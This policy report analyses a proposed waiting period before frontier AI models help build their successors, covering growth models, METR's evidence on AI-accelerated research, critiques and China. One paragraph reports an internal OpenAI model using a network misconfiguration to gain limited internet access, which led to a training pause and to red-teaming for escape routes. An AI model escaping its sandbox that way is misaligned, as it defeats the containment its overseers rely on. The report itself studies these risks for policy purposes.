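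### A wait before a model helps build the next

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous models, including ones used only internally. The main new idea was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. After training a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

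Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work.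 The company says that no incident prompted the delay, and that it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during that time.

OpenAI had already paused some of its work twice. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI, explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal model used a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then cut off live internet access during frontier training and set its strongest models to look for ways out.

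These pauses were probably too short to test whether either company would keep waiting while a rival overtook it. Companies also can't easily agree to wait together. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

### How much a wait would slow progress

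Suppose a company takes *g* days to produce each generation of models and a rule adds a wait of *w* days. The number of generations in a year is

N = 365 / (g + w)

Without a wait, the company produces four generations a year, one every three months (*g* = 91). A 14-day wait reduces that to about 3.5, and a 90-day wait to about 2. If every generation brings the same proportional improvement, the doubling time lengthens in proportion to the time between generations. The table applies this to METR's 131-day doubling time.

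| Wait | Generations per year | Doubling time | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 131 days | about 330-fold |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 151 days | about 150-fold |
| 60 days | 2.4 | 217 days | about 33-fold |
| 90 days | 2 | 260 days | about 19-fold |

On these figures, a law that takes 36 months would still fall far behind even with a 90-day wait. Limiting growth to fourfold over 36 months would require a wait of about nine and a half months, close to the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August.

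Three months is a reasonable length for a generation. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. The weak assumption is that useful work on the next model stops during the wait. Under Amodei's proposal it would continue, because researchers would still have the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The company would therefore fall behind by roughly the length of the wait once, rather than in every generation.

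Developers can also make progress without a new model. They can build better software around an existing one, give it more computing time for each question, or retrain it in steps too small to count as "significantly greater". Each would weaken the effect of a wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tried to allow for continuing research by using the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants.

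*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on two earlier milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's six-week training delay did much worse in the estimates, pushing back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei had called the same delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that separate the leading American companies. The two sets of estimates come from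 essentially the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Both also depend on uncertain assumptions about how much research speeds up as AI improves.

A fixed wait restrains developers more as they get faster. If AI cut the time needed for each generation to one month, a company with no wait would produce 12 generations a year. In this simple example, a 14-day wait would reduce that to about eight, and a 90-day wait to three. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Unlike a compute threshold, a wait measured in days also keeps its force as computing gets cheaper.

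### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The value of waiting depends on how much the newest models help build the next ones. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

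The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. The tests also consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

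METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. AI still could not make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. This is a good reason not to let a company decide alone when a wait should begin.

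Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to additional computing power and organisational investment.

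On 29 November The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The situation may have changed in the weeks after the October finding, or he may have used the phrase loosely to mean any help from AI. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but it describes a slightly earlier period.

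The amount of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the speed of progress. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Even METR's estimate of the acceleration in progress is far smaller.

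METR's figures suggest a rough upper limit on how much a wait could slow Anthropic today. If its models are improving at 1.9 times the old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, losing all that extra help would reduce the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate, a fall of less than 40%. A wait would remove only the part of that help that the newest model adds, so the simple example, in which progress halves, overstates the current effect. The example would become more realistic as AI did more of the research. If Google DeepMind's October finding applies more widely, a wait would slow developers very little, but the feedback it is meant to restrain would also be weak.

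### Too weak, or too convenient for the leaders?

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the United States cannot make AI safe by slowing down on its own. He believes researchers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

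Amodei replies that the world would lose great benefits by stopping, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely. He does want coordination with China, and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, national rules much stronger than a 90-day wait might provide most of that time, but no country can provide ten years by itself.

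David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable, since OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call, and testing and evaluators would cost small companies proportionally more. But the waiting period would mostly restrain the leading companies. A company catching up could use any model that had finished its wait, and its own models might not be capable enough to trigger one.

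*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that a company should remain liable for harm even if it has followed the new rules. A company seeking protection from regulation would usually ask for the opposite. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, so legislators have good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports rather than by its chief executive's essays.

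### Defining the activity to slow down

A ban on self-improvement would have to define the term. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a company's training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Developers have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, and Amodei agrees that a broad range lies between such routine help and a model that builds its successor alone. His waiting period avoids part of the problem by restricting the newest models instead of defining a forbidden kind of research, but officials would still have to decide which uses of a model help improve future ones.

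A stricter rule might be easier to enforce. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a waiting period during which a developer could use a new model internally only for safety testing. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact parameters. It would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving many agents or long tasks, take longer to find. If another model was already causing damage, the auditor could let the developer use a new one early to stop it.

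A series of small improvements to a model would eventually trigger another wait, because the proposal compares each new version with the last model that completed one. The developer could continue training the model during the wait. Annawang chose not to block this training because researchers would keep finding better methods and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

Someone would still have to measure whether one model was substantially more capable than another, and Kinniment and colleagues found that this is getting harder for the abilities that matter most here. Officials would also need to ensure that developers used the time well. Lorica doubts that requiring companies to release a model to the public three to nine months before using it in research would reveal much, because customers cannot access a developer's training systems. Thorough internal testing during a short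 wait could be more useful than a long wait without such testing.

### China

The usual objection to slowing American companies is that Chinese ones would catch up. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay American companies by 126 days. If Chinese companies did not slow down at all, that delay would use up between a third and two-thirds of the lead. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed models.

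Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American work, which remains disputed. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Tighter controls could preserve more of the American lead than a wait of a few weeks would lose, but smuggling already weakens the existing ones.

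### A speed limit also needs a law

A mandatory wait would have to pass through the same slow legislature as any other rule. Amodei published an outline, not a bill, about five weeks before a new Congress was due to begin. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, but most of its provisions would not apply for 18 months. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027. A later start could miss the period of fastest progress.

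Lifland and colleagues argue that the government could require companies to slow down after almost no preparation of its own, at least under the simplest rules. Checking that a company has stopped improving its models is easier than judging whether each model is safe, so a regulator could be set up sooner. Officials would still need legal authority to give the order. The administration's export licence requirement in June shows that they might stretch an existing law to claim that authority, at the risk of losing in court.

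A short bill containing only a waiting period and an emergency power might be worth passing before a complete one, because an early waiting period would give Congress more time to write the harder rules on testing and liability. Companies can start sooner, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but Anthropic can end that experiment at any time.
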